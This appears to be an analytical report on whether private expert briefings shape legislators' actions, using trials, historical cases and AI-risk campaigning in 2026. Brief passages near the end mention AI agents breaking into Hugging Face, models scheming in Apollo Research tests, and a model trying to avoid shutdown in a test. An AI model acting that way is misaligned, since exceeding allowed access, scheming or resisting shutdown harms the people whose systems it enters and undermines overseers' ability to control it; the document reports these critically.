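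The International AI Safety Report also revisits its subject regularly, which suits AI better than a single study does. The first edition was finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them before publication. In October and November 2025 the team issued shorter updates because a yearly report could not keep up.

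However, no legislature commissions the report or sets its questions. A senator could use it to check a company's general claims about AI risk, but it would not cover whether a particular bill's 45-day period for testing new models is long enough. Congress could ask the National Academies that question, but would probably wait a year for the answer.

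## Whether briefings change what legislators think and do

Careful review makes expert advice more trustworthy, but the advice helps lawmaking only if legislators act on it. Sceptics think they seldom do, because legislators mostly respond to voters, party leaders and dramatic events, and use facts to defend positions they have already taken.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) argues that legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time, because lobbyists, party leaders, journalists and constituents all try to change legislators' positions, and they cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects.

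Supporters of briefings point to how little legislators know about many of the bills before them. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, recalls that in 1971 the Texas House unanimously praised Albert DeSalvo for his work in "population control". DeSalvo was known as the Boston Strangler, and a member had proposed the resolution as a prank on his colleagues. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Christian Fong recalled reading bills that had come before Congress and being unable to make sense of about three quarters of them. A short explanation might well decide how a legislator acts on a bill they don't understand.

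Legislators who are already interested in a subject are more likely to attend briefings on it, so comparing those who attended with those who did not cannot settle whether briefings change what they think or do. Researchers have therefore run trials that randomly assigned who received the information.

### Briefings from a legislative staffer

In 2015 Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators in a southern state. He wrote one-page reports on 16 bills intended to help veterans. For each of 76 members of the lower house, he picked four of the bills at random and spent about 15 minutes explaining what they would change and what they would cost. He told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

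Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had explained to them and 8.1% of the others. The gap was still about 5 percentage points after he adjusted for differences between bills and between members, and a gap that size would seldom arise by chance. The meetings therefore produced about 15 extra cosponsorships, or one for every 20 times he explained a bill to a member.

Members seem to have paid attention to what the briefings said. Zelizer's briefings criticized one bill, which contained a serious drafting error. Among members he had not briefed on the bill, 93% voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those he had briefed. The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some members may have acted on a criticism that no longer applied. Zelizer singled out this bill after the trial, and one bill is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a briefing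 can keep influencing votes after it is out of date.

The briefings worked mainly on members who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a member had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. A briefing raised the chance of cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among members with an average record of backing the sponsor, but made little difference among those who rarely did. This pattern is less certain than the main result, because it was clear in records from the same session, which the briefings could have affected, but not in records from the session before.

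Information also spread between colleagues. Legislators in this state shared offices, and their assistants worked in a common room. Zelizer repeated the trial in 2016 and combined the two years' data. He told the Niskanen Center that a briefing affected a member's office mate about 60% as much as it affected the member. In his dissertation, he had put the figure at nearly 80%, so the exact size is uncertain. Briefings affected office mates only on bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members consulted their neighbours when they had to vote.

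Fong found something similar in Congress by looking at members who joined a committee partway through a session. Colleagues who often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. These findings make it more plausible that ControlAI's supporters in the UK Parliament won over colleagues who had never met the group, but mistakes could spread in the same way.

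Conditions in Zelizer's trials were unusually favourable. Lobbyists for 737 groups had registered in the state, but none of those groups represented veterans, so he had little competition. Most of the bills were popular and obscure. Extra cosponsors did not guarantee that a bill became law. One bill would have let students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer, but it failed because of its cost.

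### The same facts from a lobbyist

Most people who brief legislators on AI work for a company or a campaign, so it matters whether an outsider can have the same effect as a caucus staffer. Camp and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 81 members of the same southern legislature and 16 veterans' bills. Some members were due to hear about four of the bills from a caucus staffer, apparently Zelizer again. Others were due to hear the same facts from a disabled veteran who campaigned on the issue and knew many legislators. The rest heard from neither.

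The researchers also ran three trials in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding. The researchers counted how many legislators then posted messages of support on Twitter.

| Trial | How the facts arrived | Measure of support | No facts sent | Facts from lobbyist | Facts from staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | In person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
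| North, 2016 | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | not tested |
| North, 2017 | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | not tested |
| North, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Much of the gap between 16.3% and 26.7% in the staffer's result came from chance. Two bills that many members would have cosponsored anyway happened to be drawn unusually often for the staffer to explain.

To see how this can mislead, suppose that briefings have no effect, and that half of all members cosponsor a popular bill while a tenth cosponsor an ordinary one. If half of the bills the staffer explains are popular, members will cosponsor 30% of the bills they hear about. If a tenth of the bills in the comparison group are popular, they will cosponsor 14% of those. The staffer will appear to have raised support by 16 percentage points.

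Camp and colleagues corrected for this by comparing members' decisions on the same bill, which reduced the staffer's effect to 4 points. This is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of being assigned a briefing, whether or not the meeting took place. Missed meetings do not explain the reduction, because the raw figures also included members whose meetings did not happen, and the staffer met 25 of the 29 members assigned to him.

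The corrected estimate is also imprecise, with a range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. For the lobbyist, the estimate was a loss of 1.2 points, with a range from a loss of about 5 to a gain of about 3. Camp and colleagues concluded that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, and that non-partisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. The two ranges overlap too much for the 2016 trial to establish this, though it is a reasonable reading alongside the 2015 result. The 2015 trial is not fully independent support, because it took place in the same chamber, apparently with the same briefer.

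The northern trials are weaker evidence about private briefings. An email is easy to ignore, and very few legislators tweeted, regardless of what they received. In the first of these trials, the difference between 2.9% and 1.4% was six tweets versus three.

Personal contact may matter more than the facts. Camp and colleagues describe a trial by Grose and colleagues (2022), in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking their aides to dinner but not by meeting them in the capitol building. In another trial, Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, but found some evidence that calls from constituents had an effect.

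All four of Camp and colleagues' trials also took place after the bills had been drafted. Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill, or over a few key members, than over how much support it gets. Congress was still at the drafting stage on AI safety in 2026, so the results do not show that companies and campaigners were wasting their time.

### Trials with AI policy and scientific research

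*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) describes a trial about AI itself. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information, a story or just a description of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers then recorded who clicked on a link for more material, or signed up for or attended an online seminar.

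Compared with a plain description, expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. If 10 offices in 100 would have responded to the plain description, about 13 would have responded to either alternative. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economic competition. Offices in well-staffed legislatures responded more, so the legislatures most in need of help were harder to reach.

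Measured by clicks, a vivid story attracts as much attention as evidence does. This is useful to a campaigner trying to get a first meeting, but it gives legislators a reason for caution, because the story may describe an unusual case. A click shows only that someone was curious, and that person may have been an aide.

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration connects academics with legislators and tries to provide information that offices have asked for. Its staff find out what an office is working on, then arrange meetings with researchers trained to explain evidence without lobbying. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme on child and family policy in the 2019–2021 Congress, randomly choosing which offices received help.

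Scott, Crowley and colleagues (2024) found in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* that those offices were over 20% more likely than the others to introduce bills on the subject that included research evidence. The offices also reported placing over 7% more value on such evidence, but they did not introduce more bills. The help seems to have changed how legislators pursued goals they already had, which was partly the programme's aim and is also what a sceptic would predict. The people who tested the programme had helped develop it, though an independent study of the participants found that offices valued the meetings.

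Members of the same team tried a cheaper method, called SCOPE, during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which academics sent up to 75 emails with short research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees. Another 1,016 legislators received none. Over 16 months, the first group published an estimated 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used the language of research than the second.

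The effect was small in absolute terms. Legislators who received the emails averaged 1.59 such posts, and the others averaged 1.36. The researchers searched for about 200 phrases but did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a post that misused a statistic would still have counted.

### What the trials did not measure

None of these researchers tested whether legislators understood the subject better. They counted visible acts such as cosponsorships, clicks and posts, but a member who cosponsors a bill after a good explanation may not remember the explanation a week later. The researchers came closest to measuring belief when they asked congressional offices how much they valued research.

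The trials also provide little evidence on whether effects last. Zelizer counted cosponsorships in the same session he gave the briefings. Camp and colleagues compared legislators who received a lobbyist's research in one year, both years or neither, and found no sign that repetition helped, but each group had so few tweets that they could easily have missed an effect.

No one tested a briefing about a risk that is both extreme and disputed. Few legislators object to helping veterans, and an expert can tell them what a bill will cost without causing controversy. But experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and a politician who endorses the warning may look foolish. Zelizer expected legislators to influence one another less on prominent or contested issues, because they would already know more about them. AI risk is contested, but most of the parliamentarians whom García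 Martínez briefed for ControlAI knew little about it. Their unfamiliarity makes them easier to persuade, though the disagreement among experts also gives them a reason to doubt what they hear.

### What ControlAI's signatures can show

ControlAI's campaign is the largest documented effort to brief legislators on extinction risk, but it had no comparison group. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, assesses the campaign favourably. They disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They report that 125 UK parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, and that about 48.5% of the parliamentarians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI signed afterwards.

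The post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in about a year, and Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year. These figures suggest that ControlAI recruited quickly for its size. They do not show that its briefings changed anyone's mind, because the post does not compare the legislators it briefed with similar legislators who received no briefing.

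The same success rate could arise without any persuasion if legislators who are already willing to sign are more likely to attend. For example, ControlAI might invite 300 legislators, of whom 60 would sign the statement if anyone asked and 240 would refuse whatever they heard. If 48 from each group attended, half of the 96 attendees would sign.

The real members were probably less fixed in their views. García Martínez recalled that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down. But a member who already distrusted technology companies might have been willing to sign even without learning this.

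Some members might also have signed if a letter had simply asked for their support without explaining anything, so signatures alone don't show that ControlAI's briefings persuaded them. In two of their email trials, Camp and colleagues sent everyone the same request but included the research for only some recipients. ControlAI could likewise ask every member to sign and brief only some of them.

Inviting legislators in random order would deal with selection. ControlAI has too few staff to meet everyone at once, so it could choose at random who waits. Suppose the group lists 200 members it has never approached, invites 100 of them in spring and leaves the other 100 until autumn. By summer, 40 of the invited members have accepted a meeting and 20 of those have signed. In the waiting group, 8 have signed after reading the news or talking to colleagues. The invitations then produced about 12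 signatures, rather than the 20 that ControlAI would otherwise have credited to its meetings.

The comparison must include the 60 invited members who declined. Leaving them out would bring back the original problem, since the waiting group also contains people who would decline. Signatories might recruit colleagues in the waiting group, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were. Drawing lots for whole groups of members who work closely together would reduce this distortion. An outside researcher could ask both groups before the autumn meetings what they believed and why, which would measure understanding as well as support.

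Influence on the text of a bill is easier to trace than influence on opinion. The Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the cybersecurity amendment of March 2026 with ControlAI's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, and the House of Commons had not considered it by the time of lgonza's assessment. Sobel might have wanted such a power anyway, but the claim that ControlAI helped with the drafting is more specific than its claim to have led to a debate.

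### Why Congress paid more attention in 2026

Judging by the order of events in September 2026, public warnings are more likely than private briefings to have been the immediate cause of Congress's alarm. After the Hugging Face break-in, 20 House members signed a letter calling for hearings, but on 4 September Irwin reported that no committee seemed to be planning any. A congressional aide told her that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

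Four days later Jacob Coxon posted his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. The Senate was still in recess, so the return to work cannot explain these calls. Bernie Sanders's private session with scientists cannot have prompted them either, because it came a week afterwards.

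Coxon may have been persuasive partly because he had given up his shares in Anthropic to speak. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were also publicly asking for regulation. Earlier briefings could still have prepared some members to take the warnings seriously. Researchers could check whether offices that ControlAI had briefed reacted sooner than similar offices it had not. Nobody appears to have done so, and the result would be hard to interpret because the offices it met were not chosen at random.

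The warnings did not persuade the senior Democrat on one congressional committee, who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This legislator supported a special committee on AI so that their staff would not have to spend time learning about it. These reactions are consistent with Zelizer's finding that briefings work best on people who are already sympathetic.

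Greater attention did not produce agreement on what to do. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But the two had worked together on AI since 2023, and their cooperation did not show that a majority supported the bill. President Trump also still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

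Even members who accepted that AI was dangerous wanted different laws, and another briefing on the danger would not settle how much power a regulator should have. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, had a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a person could use to stop an AI system. Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that the country needed AI to flourish. Supporters of regulation also disagreed about the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI backed the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself. On 25 September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) still reported little agreement.

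### Party division over AI

Briefings may have more influence before the parties take sides. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied AI policy in US states during an early period when the parties often cooperated. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed AI laws. The survey and the state cases both showed broad bipartisan support, even for some kinds of regulation that might have been controversial.

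Jacobson and colleagues thought this cooperation was possible because neither party yet owned the issue. Supporters of a bill could describe the problem in neutral terms, choose mild remedies and attach AI to a policy area where the parties had no long-running dispute. Legislators also deferred to academics and other experts they saw as non-partisan. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more organised, AI became tied to older party disputes and proposed rules became stricter.

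The evidence for the early agreement has limits. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. The researchers also chose cases in which a law had passed, which are likely to show more cooperation than failed bills would. Their evidence that division has grown since 2022 comes partly from public opinion and federal politics, so it does not show how far individual state legislators changed their minds.

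In another trial, Zelizer worked with a bipartisan caucus of first-term state legislators that chose bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Members were normally less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's views were close to their own. That reluctance almost disappeared for bills the caucus had discussed. Members-only sessions that include both parties might therefore do more for cooperation than separate office visits. But these legislators were new and dealing with ordinary state bills, and national party leaders had little reason to care how they voted.

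Congressional leaders care about AI. In September 2026 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, scheduled a narrow bill on data centres and showed no sign of planning broader regulation, while many House Democrats promised to take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. If the House passes an AI safety law soon after a change of majority, the new majority will be a more likely explanation than private briefings, unless members who heard the experts vote differently from similar members who did not.

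## How accurate private briefings have been

If a briefing changes how a legislator votes, a mistake in it can end up in law. Such mistakes are hard to find because most private briefings leave no record. Unusually full records exist for Edward Teller's private claims about a laser weapon in the 1980s and for the secret briefings on Iraqi weapons before Congress voted on war in 2002, because officials later investigated both.

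### How to judge accuracy

To check a briefing, someone needs a claim with a date and a clear test, such as "an AI model will design a drug that regulators approve by 2030," rather than one like "AI will transform medicine."

Briefers also mix facts, forecasts and values. If a briefer says that AI agents broke into a company's computers, investigators can check this against the company's logs. If the briefer adds that such break-ins will become common, listeners have to wait to find out. A call to ban the agents also depends on how much benefit people should give up for safety, and no later event can prove that judgement right or wrong.

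A fair assessment of private briefings includes both false alarms and missed dangers. The Iraq briefings raised a false alarm, while JASON, in its 2017 report on AI, told the Pentagon to expect little from methods that soon transformed the field.

Accuracy is also different from good reasoning. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), senators observed that a careful analyst can be completely wrong and a careless one completely right. The committee's staff therefore tried to ignore postwar findings in Iraq until they had finished judging the prewar analysis. By that standard, a briefer who exaggerates weak evidence has done a bad job even if the claim later proves true.

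The known cases make briefings look worse than they are, because people investigate failures and seldom check successes. Suppose officials give 100 briefings, 90 of them accurate. If investigators examine five of the inaccurate briefings and one of the accurate ones, five of the six cases on record will be failures. We therefore cannot estimate how often briefings fail from the laser and Iraq cases, although they can show how briefings go wrong.

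### Edward Teller and the X-ray laser

Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, co-founded the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In the early 1980s its physicists were trying to build a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The explosion would flood thin rods with energy, and the rods would emit beams of X-rays just before they vaporised. In theory the beams could destroy missiles in space. The laboratory called its first design Excalibur.

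On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, about the laser. He said that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's nuclear design work, thought both statements were too optimistic. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the unclassified version of a briefing to a member of Congress, describes the dispute in detail.

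Within a week Woodruff had drafted a correction. He wanted to say that the agreement was only "solid" and "qualitative", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send the letter. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who knew the project and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

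Part of this dispute had no clear answer, because GAO found no agreed figure at which a result stopped being "qualitative" and became "quantitative". The claim about engineering was easier to test. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, told GAO in 1988 that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

A year later, Teller made a bolder claim in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He described Super-Excalibur, a much brighter laser design. He told Nitze that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles if they came into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was then mostly a theory, and the laboratory had not tested it in a nuclear explosion.

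Woodruff drafted another correction. At the current level of funding, he wrote, the laboratory could not reach even Excalibur's brightness that century. With about $150 million a year for several years it might, but a complete weapon would take billions more. He thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would ever build a weapon close to the one Teller had described. Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He said he had no problem with the comments on the laser, but a request for money should go through the Energy Department, and Woodruff should make his case to Nitze in person.

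Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze on 7 February 1985, going through Teller's letter in detail. He had also met Keyworth briefly the year before. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, and he never got to discuss the laser with McFarlane. He also couldn't get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed Casey that April, relying on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong.

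Keyworth had become worried by 11 June, when he warned the White House chief of staff in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President* (Keyworth, 1985) that Wood had made "rather startling claims" for the laser and that its feasibility was uncertain. He expected Teller to tell Reagan that one device could destroy every Soviet missile, warhead and decoy. Batzel was therefore right that Keyworth could allow for Teller's optimism, but Reagan was not a physicist. Teller saw the president for about 15 minutes that afternoon, and historians have found no minutes of the meeting.

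### What legislators heard about the laser

There is little evidence of what Teller told legislators. An anonymous source at Livermore said that Teller and Wood had met people on Capitol Hill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). The newspaper also reported that promising accounts of the laser had helped the laboratory win more federal money, so Teller's optimism may have reached Congress indirectly.

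Legislators also heard from more cautious people. Six days after meeting Nitze, Woodruff gave a presentation to a Senate working group on missile defence. He mentioned the brightness that Super-Excalibur was meant to achieve but gave no date for achieving it. In April 1986, GAO investigators told two House members in a classified briefing that the laser was a research programme with many unresolved issues (GAO 1986). That briefing was accurate, but it attracted far less attention than Teller's letters.

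The plainest correction came at a House Armed Services Committee hearing in February 1986, almost 14 months after Teller's letter to Nitze. Answering a question, Batzel said there were "no data at this stage" to support the desk-sized weapon. He later told GAO that there were no data against it either.

### The inquiries into Teller's claims

Woodruff resigned as an associate director in October 1985 and complained to the university in April 1987. That October, a group of scientists who mostly opposed Reagan's missile defence programme made his letter of complaint public. Woodruff wrote that Batzel had refused to let him correct Teller's claims, but Batzel described his own instructions as a preference.

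The Energy Department had already asked two physicists to investigate. They found that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals, not for the laboratory. One of them, John Foster, reported that the officials who heard the claims felt nobody had misled them. Foster had helped found Livermore and once directed it, so he was not fully independent. The other investigator, George Dacey, thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

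GAO further weakened Woodruff's case by finding that the laboratory's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. For example, two weeks after drafting his first correction, he described two of Teller's three measurements as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed also disagreed with one another about whether Teller's statements were accurate.

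GAO's investigators compared Teller's statements with those of the laboratory's managers, which they accepted without checking. They could therefore show that the managers sometimes said similar things to Teller, but not that any of them was right. The Scientist reported in 1989 that Representative Pete Stark called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and wanted GAO to retract it, but that the agency refused. It also reported that John Dingell's House committee looked into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair.

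The university's special assistant for the laboratories called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion". Deborah Blum, a journalist who covered the story, wrote in an American Physical Society newsletter that the university had never formally investigated Woodruff's claims. In the same issue, Paul Brown, who led an arms control office at Livermore, defended the university's management but said Woodruff was right to worry about how the assessments had influenced policy.

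Nobody has built the weapon Teller described. His defenders can point out that he wrote "potentially" and "in principle", and told McFarlane that success would take "considerable luck". These qualifiers make the letters hard to prove false, and Batzel relied on them when he defended Teller. But they would have been little help to a reader who could not tell a remote possibility from a likely one, and they are harder to remember than the claim that a desk-sized weapon could destroy an entire missile force.

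### The Iraq briefings of 2002

In October 2002 Congress was deciding whether to authorise an attack on Iraq. The intelligence agencies had just completed a National Intelligence Estimate, which is meant to be their most authoritative joint assessment of a subject. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

Senators also heard about the weapons in person. Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, described one briefing in a January 2004 speech (Congressional Record, 2004). He said that briefers in a secure room at the Capitol had told him and nearly every other senator that Saddam Hussein could deliver chemical and biological weapons with drones. The briefers added that ships in the Atlantic could launch the drones against East Coast cities. Nelson concluded that the country was in "imminent peril" and voted for war.

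This is one senator's memory of a meeting about 15 months earlier, and by then he had reason to explain his vote. He may also have overstated the attendance, since on another occasion he said about 75 of the 100 senators were there. But the outline of his account is credible, because the Senate committee later examined the agencies' claims about drones being used against the United States.

The private claim was also stronger than the public one. That month, President Bush told the public that Iraq was "exploring ways" of using drones against the United States. Nelson said senators were told that Iraq already had the means to do so.

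The US Air Force, which operated most of the American military's drones, had disagreed from the beginning, and the classified estimate included its dissent, CBS News reported. Analysts at the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency widely shared the Air Force's view that the Iraqi drones threatened neither the United States nor Iraq's neighbours. Nelson recalled being told about the drones as fact, not as a matter in dispute. Senators could have found the dissent in the full estimate, but a briefing like the one Nelson described would have given them no reason to look for it.

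The Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings in July 2004, after its staff had interviewed more than 200 people and asked the agencies for evidence against their own conclusions. The committee found that the main judgements about Iraq's weapons "either overstated, or were not supported by" the intelligence behind them (Kerr, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, 2004). It rejected every major weapons assessment in the estimate (HeraldNet, *Report refutes premise for war*, 2004). By then American forces had searched Iraq for more than a year without finding the weapons (PBS NewsHour, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004).

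The committee left some questions for a second phase, including how the estimates compared with what searchers found after the war. It also could not fully establish what the agencies had told the president, because the White House withheld his daily intelligence briefings.

The errors had causes besides secrecy. Priest (2004) reports in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* that the CIA's public account of Iraq's weapons, published on 4 October 2002, exaggerated and distorted evidence the agency had given Congress just days earlier. Legislators with access to the secret estimate had more accurate information than the public did, though much of it was still wrong.

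In 2002 Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he was troubled to have "classified information that contradicts statements by the administration", according to a news story reprinted in the Congressional Record. He could not tell voters what the information was because of the same rules that kept outsiders from correcting the drone claim.

### Experts who disagreed but were not in the room

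Experts inside the government or its laboratories doubted what Teller's readers and Nelson's colleagues were told, but none of those experts was there to reply when the claims were first heard. Woodruff learned of Teller's letters only after Teller had sent them. The Air Force's doubts were in a document that a busy senator might not read.

The doubters had some chance to be heard. Nitze heard Woodruff's side six weeks after Teller wrote to him, and senators could have asked the Air Force for its view. But Woodruff had to find out who had received each claim and then arrange to meet each recipient, so McFarlane and Casey never heard his objections. A written dissent attached to Teller's letters would have reached everyone who read them.

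Outside critics could not easily have corrected the claims, because few people outside Livermore knew the secret test results and few outside the intelligence agencies had seen the evidence about the drones. The people best placed to correct the claims worked for the organisations that made them, and Woodruff deferred to his director's preference and did not send the letters. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports that, after the dispute became public, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to air their disagreements and said Woodruff's criticism had damaged the laboratory.

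AI companies may have the same problem. When one of them briefs Congress on the safety of an unreleased model, its own staff may be the only people who have tested the model. Jacob Coxon posted his warning about AI in September 2026 only after leaving Anthropic. A legislator who wants to hear such doubts sooner could ask the company which of its experts disagree with the briefing, and ask to meet one of them without a manager present.

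### Claims about AI since 2023

In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) put a sceptic's case to the Insight Forum of 6 December 2023. Her statement contains more argument than prediction, but she did predict that if governments set up an international scientific panel on AI safety, it might find only "a brittle consensus" because research on the subject was so new.

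Others made firmer claims in the same period. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in February 2025 that "novel risks" would come from AI agents working with little human instruction, a remark that García Martínez used in her ControlAI briefings. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on technology, made two forecasts at a hearing in July 2023. Leach (2026) quotes both in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and makes her own claim about what AI models can do.

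| Claim | Made by | Events to December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI may be only "a couple of years away" | Blumenthal, July 2023 | Models solve open problems in mathematics, but none outperforms people at nearly everything | Too early |
| AI agents will create new risks | Kyle, February 2025 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Correct on a small scale |
| A scientific panel on AI safety might find only a "brittle consensus" | Omaar, December 2023 | The International AI Safety Report's writers described their disagreements openly | Mostly wrong |
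| A pause in AI development will not happen | Blumenthal, July 2023 | Congress ordered no pause, though OpenAI paused some training | Mostly correct so far |
| AI models copy existing knowledge and do not produce it | Leach, 2026 | Models have solved problems that no person had solved | Wrong |
| AI could cause human extinction | Signatories of the 2023 statement | It has not happened, but most of those who fear it did not expect it by now | Unresolved |

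The table lists errors on both sides. Blumenthal expected superhuman AI too soon, while Leach underestimated what existing models could do. Six claims are far too few to show which side is more reliable. One sceptic's statement also cannot represent a forum whose speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng.

Some of the results depend on how strictly one reads the claim. Blumenthal said "may", so he did not commit to a date. Kyle was right about the kind of risk, but the break-in at Hugging Face was far from the loss of control he called "catastrophic". Blumenthal's forecast about a pause is unusual because senators could affect whether it came true. Leach argues that believing AI is unstoppable discourages legislators from trying to slow it down. No pause followed, as one would expect if this is true.

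Omaar's statement could also mislead a senator without containing a false sentence. Her list of ways that "God-like AI" might threaten humanity included an example of misuse in which an attacker tricks a language model into explaining how to design a deadly new pathogen. A senator might have assumed from this that the danger was far off, yet less than two years later Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards against biological misuse to some of their models.

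Her comparison with the Large Hadron Collider is weaker than it looks, because physicists had a strong reason to dismiss fears that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. Cosmic rays with more energy have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without creating one. No similar natural experiment exists for superintelligence, so the comparison does not show that the warnings about it are wrong, only that frightening predictions about technology can be.

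Her proposed institute for detecting artificial general intelligence looks better now than her analogy. Part of its job would have been to agree on a definition of the term, and three years later people still disagreed about whether the best models qualified. If an agreed definition had existed in 2023, anyone could have used it to check forecasts like Blumenthal's.

### The materials that advocates use

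García Martínez's briefings center on the 2023 statement on extinction, and the signatures on it are real. But the signatories said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not estimate the risk or endorse a law. A briefer can accurately use the list to show that many eminent people are worried, but not that they all want the same rules. Nor does the list show that most experts agree with them, since it doesn't include a count of those who would have refused to sign.

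The signatures also carry more authority than they should on some points. García Martínez's guide introduces the signatories as "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs". Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won their Nobel prizes in 2024, a year after they signed, and they won them for scientific work rather than skill at forecasting. Some parliamentarians remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Gates knows the software business well, but his fame is not evidence about superintelligence.

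Another of her talking points is that AI is "grown, not built", which is a fair simplification of how developers train a model. She quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic to show how little anyone understands the result. He said in a podcast that researchers "maybe" understood 3% of how AI systems work. Amodei was guessing, and there is no agreed way to measure such a percentage. A member who repeats the figure in a debate will probably make it sound like a measurement.

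The Apollo Research experiments she cites are better evidence, because other researchers can examine the methods. They show that some AI models could scheme in tests designed to reveal it, but not how often the models would do so in ordinary use. One of the newspaper articles García Martínez has handed to members has a headline saying that ChatGPT "tried to stop itself from being shut down", without mentioning that this happened in a test.

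Her advice on presentation makes members more likely to forget details. She recommends short, memorable points because a member who supports the campaign must be able to explain their support without notes. She also urges briefers to be honest, and nothing in her guide suggests that she wants members to believe anything false. But qualifications are the hardest part of an argument to remember, so a member can still come away with an exaggerated version of what an honest briefer said.

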